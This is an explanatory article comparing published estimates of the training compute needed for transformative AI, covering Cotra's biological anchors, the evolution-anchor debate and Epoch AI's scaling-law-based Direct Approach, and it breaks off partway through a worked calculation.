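# How much compute would transformative AI take? Comparing the estimates and why they differ

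## What an estimate of required training compute says

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Since 2020, several researchers have tried to estimate how much would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. To judge when transformative AI might arrive, forecasters compare these estimates with the compute that companies can afford now or will be able to afford later.

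Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The best-known set comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). One of her calculations starts from all the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and its median is about 10^28 operations. Another starts from the brain's processing power and centres on about 3 × 10^34, according to a 2022 guide to her report by the research institute Epoch AI. In a comment on his essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett centred his estimate on about 10^32. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median of 10^36.

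Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* assumes that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 operations in 2023. At that price, the smallest of the four training runs would cost about $25 billion, and the largest would cost about 25,000 times the world's yearly economic output. This gap is partly due to disagreement about AI, and partly due to the estimates being based on the algorithms of different years, referring to different levels of AI, or being best guesses in some cases and upper limits in others.

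### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and measures how fast a chip or a brain works. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, a common rough figure for the human brain, would need about 300,000 years to perform 10^28 FLOP. Because the amounts vary widely, people in this field count in orders of magnitude (OOM). One order of magnitude is a factor of ten and half of one is a factor of about three, so 3 × 10^34 is about midway between 10^34 and 10^35 on this scale.

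Nearly all the estimates concern neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that works on text split into pieces called tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. During training, the model predicts each next token, and a procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

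The cost of this is easy to work out. To make one guess, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again, another four. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, then:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), a language model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo applies the same factor of six to a hypothetical model with 10^17 parameters and 10^17 pieces of data. The product is 6 × 10^34 FLOP, which he writes as 10^34. The factor of six he drops is small compared with the uncertainty, which spans many orders of magnitude.

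For networks that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N in the rule has to count only those parameters. Cotra mentions this design as an exception to her own ratios.

The four estimates look like this beside some actual training runs:

| Training run or estimate | FLOP | Multiple of the largest published run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.0006 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 0.04 |
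| Largest published estimate for any run | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Cotra, from a brain's lifetime | 10^28 | 20 |
| Barnett | 10^32 | 200,000 |
| Cotra, from a brain's processing power | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million |
| Davidson | 10^36 | 2 billion |

The last column overstates the remaining distance because the estimates assume the algorithms of 2020 or 2023, and newer algorithms achieve more with each operation.

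### From compute to ability

Developers usually measure the benefit of more compute by loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss falls so regularly as models and their training data grow that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small training runs and predict the loss of a large one before anyone pays for it. Researchers can use scaling laws to answer questions like those *Now this is forecasting* lists, such as how much better a model gets with twice the compute and whether the answer changes with less data.

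A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not which jobs the model could do. Estimating a compute requirement therefore means linking loss to job performance, and much of the argument is about that link. In the version of his essay that Epoch AI published, Barnett is fairly optimistic about it. He cites Owen (2023), who found that average scores across broad collections of test questions rise smoothly with scale. He grants that some abilities seem to appear abruptly at a certain model size, and that researchers dispute how common or important this is. But he argues that abrupt jumps mostly occur on narrow tasks, while economic value comes from doing many complementary things well. That is plausible, but as he admits, nobody has data on how AI is improving at the vast majority of tasks in the economy.

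### What counts as transformative

"Transformative" describes an effect on the world rather than any particular ability. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained that the definition deliberately leaves everything else open, including whether a system has feelings, and that its drawback is a lack of concreteness. She needed a proxy to calculate anything, so she chose the compute required to train a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work everywhere.

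Davidson's estimate is for AI that could "readily" perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By "readily" he means that organisations would find the necessary engineering and workflow changes profitable, and could complete them within a year if they made it a priority. Epoch AI uses one demanding task, writing scientific work that readers cannot tell from the real thing, because it thinks an AI that mastered this would probably be transformative.

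These targets are similar, but small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Zershaaneh Qureshi gives an example from expert surveys in *Timelines to transformative AI* (2024). The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and also when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do so. The definitions are nearly the same, but the dates by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of each were more than 60 years apart. Estimates of compute involve more calculation than survey answers, but they are not entirely free of this problem. Epoch AI relied on a poll of its own researchers for two of its three main inputs.

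### What the claim is, and what it leaves open

A compute requirement is the amount of training compute that would be enough to reach a stated level of AI with the algorithms of a stated year. An estimate of it is a claim about a hypothetical situation. Davidson holds that experts in 2020 could have trained AI that does practically all cognitive tasks if they had been given 10^36 FLOP and some two to five years to experiment with that much compute and plan how to use it. He thinks they would not have needed a new paradigm. Cotra also asks about 2020 algorithms, and assumes that researchers have the data and training environments they need.

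An estimate of required training compute needs to specify which year's algorithms it assumes. Algorithms improve, so training the same AI takes less compute in later years. An estimate of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is therefore more optimistic than one of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, since it implies that less compute would be enough by 2023.

The objection to such estimates that Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, hears most often is that no amount of trial-and-error training with present methods would teach a machine everything a human learns. He writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this may be correct but that he would not bet on it, partly because people who argue this way have not been able to define "true reasoning" well enough to predict which tasks will be hard for AI. Cotra gives a probability of about 10% to a related possibility, that the compute required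 is larger than any of her biological comparisons would suggest, and considers 25% defensible.

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to make assumptions about the price of computing, the willingness to spend and the pace of algorithmic progress. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements, but his median year for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks was 2043, while Cotra's was 2053. His date was earlier because he expected larger budgets and assumed that AI would speed up the research that makes further AI cheaper.

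The estimate also doesn't predict how anyone will build such a system. Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force method. Karnofsky lists alternatives that could take less compute: engineers might program some of the abilities by hand, discover far more efficient training methods, or combine many specialised systems. He also warns that the estimate could be too optimistic, because compute is of little use unless researchers can give the machine a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively difficult for a task like original science.

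### Medians, spreads and ceilings

Each of these researchers spreads probability over powers of ten rather than giving a single number. Cotra's main calculation multiplies the size of the model, the amount of experience it needs and the time before each piece of experience yields useful feedback. She thinks a suitable network could have anywhere from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and the time could be anywhere from one second to several years. Multiplying uncertain factors adds their exponents, so it makes sense to express the uncertainty as a range of exponents.

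The usual summary is the median, the point with half of the probability on each side, because an ordinary average would mislead. If someone gives even odds to 10^30 and 10^36, the average is 5 × 10^35, which is determined almost entirely by the larger number, while the midpoint of the exponents is 10^33. Kokotajlo puts the median of Cotra's combined distribution at roughly 10^35 FLOP. He explains that this means answering "50%" when asked whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough, so a smaller amount such as 10^33 might also be enough.

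Two estimates can have overlapping distributions even when their medians are far apart. Barnett's estimate is 10^32, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If his distribution is normal on a log scale, it implies about a two-in-three chance that the requirement is between 10^29 and 10^35, and about a one-in-eleven chance that it is above Davidson's 10^36.

Cotra lowers the probability at the low end of her distributions because developers have already tried small amounts of compute. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and, by Cotra's estimate, around $1 million to train. If that much compute or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, she argues, some company would already have trained it, or at least something with a massive economic impact. She sets the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduces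 it between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removes about 30% of the probability from her lifetime calculation and less than 5% from most of the others. The correction was rough in 2020, and it assumes that companies could recognise and pay for a profitable training run.

Comparing one source's central estimate with another's upper bound can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Epoch AI calculates how much compute it would take to train a model to imitate human experts so well that a judge could not reliably tell them apart. That much would be enough to automate the experts' reasoning, but another method might need less compute, so the result is an upper bound. Epoch AI calls the bound soft because it holds only under a given set of assumptions. It doubts that the bound exceeds the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, as long as today's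 type of model remains dominant.

Epoch AI uses a judgement-based adjustment to turn the ceiling into a central estimate. It takes each value's distance in orders of magnitude from 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, and reduces that distance to five-sevenths. For example, a ceiling of 10^39 FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude above 10^25. Five-sevenths of 14 is 10, so the value becomes 10^35 FLOP, which is lower by a factor of 10,000.

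*A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives both a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about 10^40 FLOP and a central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35, with 2022 algorithms. The central estimate is below Davidson's, but a reader who mistook the upper bound for a best guess would think it was well above his.

### Four ways to reach a figure

Cotra uses six "anchors" to estimate training compute from biological quantities, such as the brain's processing power or the computation it performs over a lifetime. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's Direct Approach extrapolates a scaling law to the point where a model's writing becomes practically indistinguishable from an expert's. Davidson estimates the compute required for different levels of automation. His best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36. Kokotajlo instead fixes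 the budget at about 10^35 FLOP and asks what people could build with it and how likely it is that the result would be transformative.

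## Estimates that start from the brain

A human brain can do science, run a company and learn a new trade, and producing one took a finite amount of biological computation. Cotra takes this as evidence that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. It is harder to decide which computation to count. One could count what a single brain performs while a child grows up, or what all nervous systems performed while evolution was producing that brain. The second count is about 10^17 times the first.

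Two of Cotra's six anchors are counts of this kind. The other four are based on the brain's processing power and on how long a model that powerful would have to train. For each anchor, she assumes it is the best guide available and estimates how much compute a transformative model would take with 2020 algorithms. After making all six estimates, she decides how much to trust each anchor.

### The formula behind four of the anchors

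For the anchors that start from processing power, she uses this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much material as a person would in one second. For a language model reading ordinary prose, it is the time taken to read three or four words. A model that uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but reads a thousand times faster than a person has the same F as a brain.

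H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of these stretches of experience, which Cotra calls data points, that the model has to go through. She sets α at 0.8 and K at about 1,700, based on how data needs grew with size in existing models.

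Like the rule 6 × N × D, the formula multiplies the compute needed to process one data point by the number of data points. It also includes the horizon, which is how long the model must run to get feedback. A language model gets feedback after every token, so each data point takes a fraction of a second. If feedback came only at the end of a day's work, the model would have to run for a day to get one data point. The exponent sets how fast training compute grows with model size. A model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times as many data points and about ten times as much compute to process each one, so training it takes about 63 times the compute.

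Cotra tries the formula on a small case: training a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. People need a few hours to get good at a new game, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and gives it 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The number of data points is 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^10. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and by 10^11 FLOP gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her printed formula has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, which would give about 4 × 10^26, but the total she states is the one for 3 × 10^9.)

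That training run would have cost about $200 million at the 10^17 FLOP per dollar she assumes for 2020. She uses this result to explain why nobody had yet trained a model that learned new skills in this way. By her numbers, the models were too small and the horizons too short, and a model that learns video games was not worth $200 million to anyone. Her explanation is consistent with the facts of 2020, but so is the simpler explanation that the method does not work.

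### Three horizons and a genome

She sets F at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. This is ten times her central estimate for the human brain, which draws on Joe Carlsmith's investigation for Open Philanthropy. The extra factor of ten allows for 2020 designs being less efficient than the brain. She expects such a model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.

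The horizon is her largest uncertainty, so she divides its range into three bands and makes a separate anchor of each:

- In the short-horizon band, feedback takes between 1 and 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. The median compute requirement is about 10^31 FLOP.
- The medium band runs from 1,000 seconds to 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Its median horizon is 8.8 hours, and the median requirement is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.
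- The long band continues from there to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, with a median of about one year. The median requirement is about 10^38 FLOP.

Within each band, every factor of ten is equally likely. Cotra gives the lower end of the long band as 8.8 hours, but a median of one year requires a lower end of 1,000,000 seconds (about 12 days). The bottom of the full range is close to the length of the shortest problems that AI systems were solving in 2020. The top is longer than it took a person in prehistoric conditions to grow up and have children, which matters if a transformative model needs an ability that evolution could improve only from one generation to the next.

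With the central values, a medium-horizon model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points of 8.8 hours each, or some 650 billion years of subjective time, far more than any brain has had. Epoch AI points out that the three network anchors do not correspond to any biological process and are more accurately described as estimates of what it takes to train a model as good as a brain. The only biological quantity in them is the brain's processing power, and everything else comes from machine learning or from judgement about the horizon.

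The genome anchor takes a second quantity from biology, the size of the human genome. Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through brains, and a genome is far more compact than the brain whose growth it directs. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so Cotra gives the model 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than in the network anchors. She keeps F at 10^16 and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, since the model would be learning what evolution learned. The smaller parameter count reduces the data so much that the median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP despite the long horizon.

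Taken literally, this would require researchers to invent, within a few years, a network that performs millions of operations per parameter, when ordinary networks perform between one and a hundred. Cotra doubts that they could. She argues that such a design would have saved a lot of money on language models and game-playing systems, so somebody would already be using it if it were easy to find. Researchers would have to understand how the genome directs brain growth, or find something equally good without that understanding. There is little evidence that present training methods could search such a compressed space effectively.

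She finds a looser reading more plausible, in which the genome only indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons. But she argues against this too. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost of training, the video-game learner would need only about 7.5 × 10^8 data points of an hour each and would cost two to three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn new skills and had not come close to this, which she regards as substantial evidence against the anchor.

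### Why the central values do not multiply out

A reader who puts these central values into the formula will not get the medians that Cotra reports. The products are all too high, and by different factors:

| Anchor | Central values multiplied (FLOP) | Reported median (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20 |
| Medium horizon | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 7 |
| Long horizon | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 2 |
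| Genome | 4 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^33 | 12 |

The three network anchors are probably unevenly spaced because of rounding. They share every input except the horizon, and the median horizons are exactly a factor of 1,000 apart, so the median requirements should be about a factor of 1,000 apart, but the reported ones are more than 3,000 apart. Epoch AI gives the same middle figure but puts the short anchor at 10^32 and the long one at 10^37, which makes the steps too small. Both sets fit if the actual medians are near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37, halfway between two powers of ten, and the two sources rounded them in opposite directions. The ratio is then about seven for all three anchors.

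That leaves a gap of roughly one order of magnitude, which also appears in the genome anchor. It probably arises because Cotra multiplies whole distributions together, not their central values. The median of a product equals the product of the medians when each factor is spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, but is lower if some factors have a longer tail towards low values. The four anchors share the distributions for F, K and the exponent, so a longer low tail in any of these would lower all four medians. Cotra does not comment on the gap, so this explanation is an inference. Her later removal of probability at the low end cannot be the cause, because it raises medians.

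A tenfold error matters little when the horizon alone varies by a factor of a billion. But because of it, anyone who changes one of her inputs and recalculates by hand should compare the result with the products in the table, not with her published medians.

### Counting the computation directly

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a person's brain performs before they reach peak productivity. Cotra assumes this takes an intelligent person about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

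She does not think a machine could learn with that little compute, even if a human lifetime is the right thing to copy. Existing systems use much more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played for about 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000. Babies may also be born with knowledge that a machine would have to acquire, such as what faces look like or how objects move.

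Another of her reasons comes from comparing other technologies with their counterparts in nature. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, found in a brief investigation that human artefacts tend to be about 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in the energy they use to run, but about 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. A brain's FLOP/s is like the energy used to run an artefact, while the computation over a lifetime is like the cost of manufacturing it. So she multiplies the lifetime count by about 1,000, a figure she admits is somewhat arbitrary, and gets a median of 10^27 FLOP with a long tail above it. Removing probability at the low end then raises the median to 10^28 FLOP.

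She sees two ways the anchor could turn out to be right. A model much smaller than a brain might be enough, provided it could learn from feedback within seconds. That would mean engineers had designed something much more efficient than natural selection did, and she knows of no strong reason to expect it. Alternatively, within two to five years of trying, researchers might get a brain-sized model to learn from far less data than the trends suggest it needs, which she also considers unlikely.

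At the other extreme, the evolution anchor assumes that human engineers can do no better than natural selection. It multiplies the time since the first nervous systems by the computation that animals were performing at any one moment. Cotra puts the time at about 10^16 seconds, since animals diverged from other life roughly 600 million years ago. She bases the computation on nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22 today. If 10^21 of them each perform about 10^4 FLOP/s, the total is 10^25 FLOP/s. The world's seven billion humans together perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but there were hardly any humans for most of that time, while the number of small animals has probably stayed similar. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode, which gives an estimate of 10^41 FLOP.

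She leaves this count unadjusted, unlike the lifetime count. The distribution around it has a long tail towards smaller amounts, because she thinks it quite possible that less compute would be enough.

### From six anchors to one distribution

Before combining the anchors, Cotra lowers the probability of compute amounts that companies had already tried. The share she removes falls steadily from 100% at 10^23 FLOP to 50% at 10^25 and zero at 10^27. The short-horizon anchor loses about 10% of its probability and the lifetime anchor loses 30%. She then scales what is left of each back up to 100%. All of the lifetime anchor's loss is below its old median, so its new median is its old 65th percentile.

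An anchor that put a lot of probability on amounts of compute that had already failed to produce transformative AI should also become less credible as a whole. Cotra puts the evidence against the lifetime anchor at almost a factor of two. The 30% loss of probability would justify a factor of only about 1.4, but she also objects that, if the anchor were right, world economic growth would jump from about 3% a year to about 30% with no intermediate stage.

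She then gives each anchor a weight, which is her probability that the true minimum is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts:

| Anchor | Quantity it starts from | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's processing power, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's processing power, size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
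| Medium horizon | Brain's processing power, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's processing power, feedback within 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Some summaries swap two of these numbers. Epoch AI, for example, gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one. Cotra writes that the three anchors that need the least compute add up to about 35%, which is correct only if the short horizon has 20%.

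The weights are judgements, and she says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She starts from the long-horizon anchor, which she regards as a cautious default. It assumes a model somewhat more powerful than a brain, data needs that keep growing as they have so far, and no way to avoid learning from experiences that last months or years. She puts about 80% probability on this much compute or less being enough. It would be too little only if present training methods stopped making progress however large the model was, or if her estimates were far too low. She sees no strong reason to be confident of either.

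Cotra can, however, imagine someone putting the 80% closer to one-third, which would put the median requirement at about 10^38 FLOP or higher. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects techniques such as human feedback to shorten the horizon, and she finds a reduction by a factor of a few hundred more plausible than one by a factor of a million.

She doesn't state a median for the combined distribution in her discussion of the anchors, but the weights give a rough estimate. The three anchors with the lowest medians hold 35% of the probability and the medium horizon holds the next 30%, so if each anchor's probability were concentrated near its own median, the combined median would be in the middle of the medium-horizon distribution, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The actual median is higher because the distributions are broad and overlap, and more of the probability from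 the lower anchors spreads above that point than spreads below it from the higher ones. The 10% for "none of these" counts as above it in any case. If each network anchor has a standard deviation of three or four orders of magnitude, the median is close to 10^35 FLOP, the value Kokotajlo gives. Swapping the short- and long-horizon weights would raise it by only a factor of two or three.

The figure of 10^35 depends mostly on the medium-horizon anchor, which depends on a guess that a transformative model would need hours or days of experience for each data point. The two anchors that count biological computation directly together have 15% of the weight and hardly affect the median.

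### Does the evolution anchor leave out the world?

The evolution anchor is disputed because many readers treat it as a ceiling, reasoning that if engineers can do at least as well as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but defends it as a way of setting limits. If the method is used that way, it matters whether the highest anchor is high enough.

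Critics object that Cotra counts only nerve cells. Nervous systems evolve in response to weather, terrain, food, predators, and the bodies they sit in, so anyone who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate those as well. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects versions of this criticism. Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's report, argues that a rerun would need a complex environment, a way to connect the simulated brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution searched, but she doesn't quantify any of these.

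Others have tried to, and their estimates depend almost entirely on how detailed the simulated world has to be. Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and simulations of the Earth's atmosphere as reference points. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for either one for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible beside 10^41. The blogger Meandering Moose argued for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom. At one FLOP per atom per second, which is almost certainly too little, that would take 10^60 FLOP.

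Cotra had considered the problem in her report. A model that works with text, code, images or video needs almost no simulated environment, because its environment is the data. For agents that learn by playing video games, as she understood it, running the game took about as much computation as running the agent, and larger agents could keep improving in the same games. She thought it likely that the model would account for most of the computation even in richer simulated worlds, but she was not confident.

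This answers the objection well for the anchors that assume training like today's, but less well for the evolution anchor, which assumes repeating natural selection. In natural selection, the environment consists largely of other evolving animals, and nobody knows how far it could be simplified and still produce intelligence.

The omission of compute for simulating the world is trivial if a coarse landscape is enough, but may be very large if every worm needs realistic physics. Suppose the simulation uses another 10^25 FLOP/s for the world, as much as for the nerve cells, which doubles the anchor. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and a plot five metres by five gets enough to run Minecraft. If the same compute is divided among 10^21 nematodes, each gets only 10^4 FLOP/s for its body and everything it touches.

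Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how simple the world could be, and gave up after about 15 hours. They explain that choosing a smaller and coarser world replaces what evolution took with a guess about what might have been enough, and the anchor was supposed to avoid such guesses.

They turned to a different approach, which Ege Erdil had proposed. Instead of counting nerve cells, Erdil starts from the energy available on Earth, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, roughly that of outer space, this much energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then makes several reductions:

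- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because each FLOP probably took that many erasures;
- a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, because real physical systems work far above the limit;
- a factor of 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy did nothing for evolution;
- a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.

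Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with human efficiency, assuming that the average joule reaching the Earth produced no more computation than a joule does in a human body or brain. Their upper bounds are about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body and 6 × 10^40 using the brain, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are lower, at about 2 × 10^37 for the body and 9 × 10^37 for the brain.

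These results do not seem to follow from the method as the two authors describe it. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that rate gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Dividing by Erdil's factor of 100 to 1,000 for energy that did nothing for evolution leaves roughly 10^44 to 10^45, which is close to Erdil's result. The lower figures must depend on further reductions that neither author explains, so they give Cotra only weak evidence that 10^41 is high enough.

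The energy approach also doesn't answer the original objection. Simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process did, so the energy that reached the Earth isn't an upper limit on the energy needed to simulate the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt accept this and write that their estimate probably doesn't include simulating the environment.

The anchor may also be too low because evolution may have been lucky to produce intelligence. Humans could only find themselves on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens, so a rerun might fail many times before it succeeded. Erdil estimates that allowing for this would raise the anchor by at most six orders of magnitude. He also gives a reason not to raise it at all: the abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have appeared within the last ten million years, which would be surprising if they had depended on a very improbable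 step.

Cotra also gives reasons the anchor may be too high. Natural populations were as large as their surroundings could feed, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. Engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests. She still left the anchor at 10^41, partly to make up for things she had not counted, such as the forerunners of nerve cells, and she calls the decision a fudge.

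Training runs suggest that the savings could be very large. AlphaStar's training took less computation than the ancestral animals in her estimate performed in one second, yet it could do far more than the earliest creatures with nerve cells. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training used about as much computation as those animals performed in two seconds. Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks that training methods designed by people are much better than evolutionary search, would reduce the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

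The outcome of this dispute barely affects the median requirement. Almost all of the evolution anchor's probability is already above 10^35 FLOP, so moving its centre to 10^45 would leave the combined median about where it is. The dispute matters to someone who relies on the anchor as an upper bound. If simulating the world takes as much compute as the highest estimates imply, 10^41 FLOP would not be enough to repeat evolution. It could still be enough to train a transformative model in some other way, which is all Cotra's estimate requires.

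## Estimates that extrapolate prediction error

Cotra's estimates depend on quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as how long a transformative model would have to run before getting useful feedback. But researchers can measure a language model's loss, and scaling laws describe how it falls as compute grows. If they knew what loss a transformative model would have, they could use a scaling law to estimate the compute it would take. Cotra considered this approach in 2020 but dropped it because it was unclear which measure of performance to extrapolate.

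Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, extrapolate the loss and work out how well a reader could tell the model's output from human writing at a given loss. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's mathematics papers were worse than those of human mathematicians, a good judge could use the flaws to tell them apart. So if no judge can, the model must be at least as good at writing papers as the mathematicians are. Alan Turing relied on the same idea in 1950, when he proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation.

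No model imitates people perfectly, so the method estimates how much of a model's output a judge would have to see to tell it from a person's. For example, if a grandmaster needs about 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster, the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster, because almost all games end sooner. But a program can play Go extremely well without playing like a person. Since skill doesn't require imitation, the method gives an upper bound on the compute required.

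*Now this is forecasting* reports that Epoch AI chose scientific writing as the task for transformative AI because it thinks automating science is the most likely way for software alone to transform the economy. Barnett acknowledges that research involves more than writing, but argues that a good and honest paper is the end product of all the other steps.

### How loss falls with compute

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

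L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. An average loss of 1.69 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 18%.

E is the lowest possible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69 nats. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. The fitted values are about 406 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

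Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model leaves room for less text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The best model size then grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of text as C^0.55. Putting these back into the formula gives the lowest reducible loss that C can buy:

reducible loss ≈ 1,070 / C^0.1535

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derives the same formula, apart from rounding. The small exponent makes progress expensive, because halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. (Barnett and Besiroglu's printed formula for the best split leaves out an exponent, but this changes the loss by less than 0.1%.)

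### How a judge gathers evidence

An ideal judge reads a text one token at a time. The text is equally likely to come from a human or the model, and the judge knows exactly how likely each is to write each token. If the human would write the next token 2% of the time and the model 1% of the time, the odds in favour of the human double. On a logarithmic scale, that adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats of evidence. Other tokens favour the model, so the total rises and falls, but on average it moves towards the correct answer.

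When a human wrote the text, the average movement per token equals the model's loss minus the entropy of human writing, which is how unpredictable the writing is even to someone who knows its statistics perfectly. This difference is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If E is a correct estimate of the entropy, the divergence equals the reducible loss, so the scaling law also predicts how fast an ideal judge learns who wrote the text.

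If the judge stops at 90% confidence, the odds must reach nine to one in either direction, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. One time in ten the evidence reaches the wrong threshold first, so the average net movement is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs is therefore about 1.76 divided by the reducible loss. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, would have a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token, so the judge would need about 13 tokens to recognise it.

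Human judges are much worse than this. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for it with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more tokens a human needs than an ideal judge. One can imagine a person who draws too weak a conclusion from every word, or one who notices only a fraction of the evidence, and on average both give the same result. The number of tokens the human judge needs is the model's k-performance:

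k = slowdown × 1.76 / reducible loss

The derivation assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout, so that one long enough sample represents the whole. Real language isn't like this, because a word can depend on something hundreds of pages earlier. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge this but consider the approximation useful.

### A worked case

Epoch AI chose values for k and the slowdown by polling its staff. It gives an 80% chance that the necessary k is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens by its estimate, so at the median the model has to pass as human for nearly four papers. The median slowdown is 53. With these medians, the calculation is:

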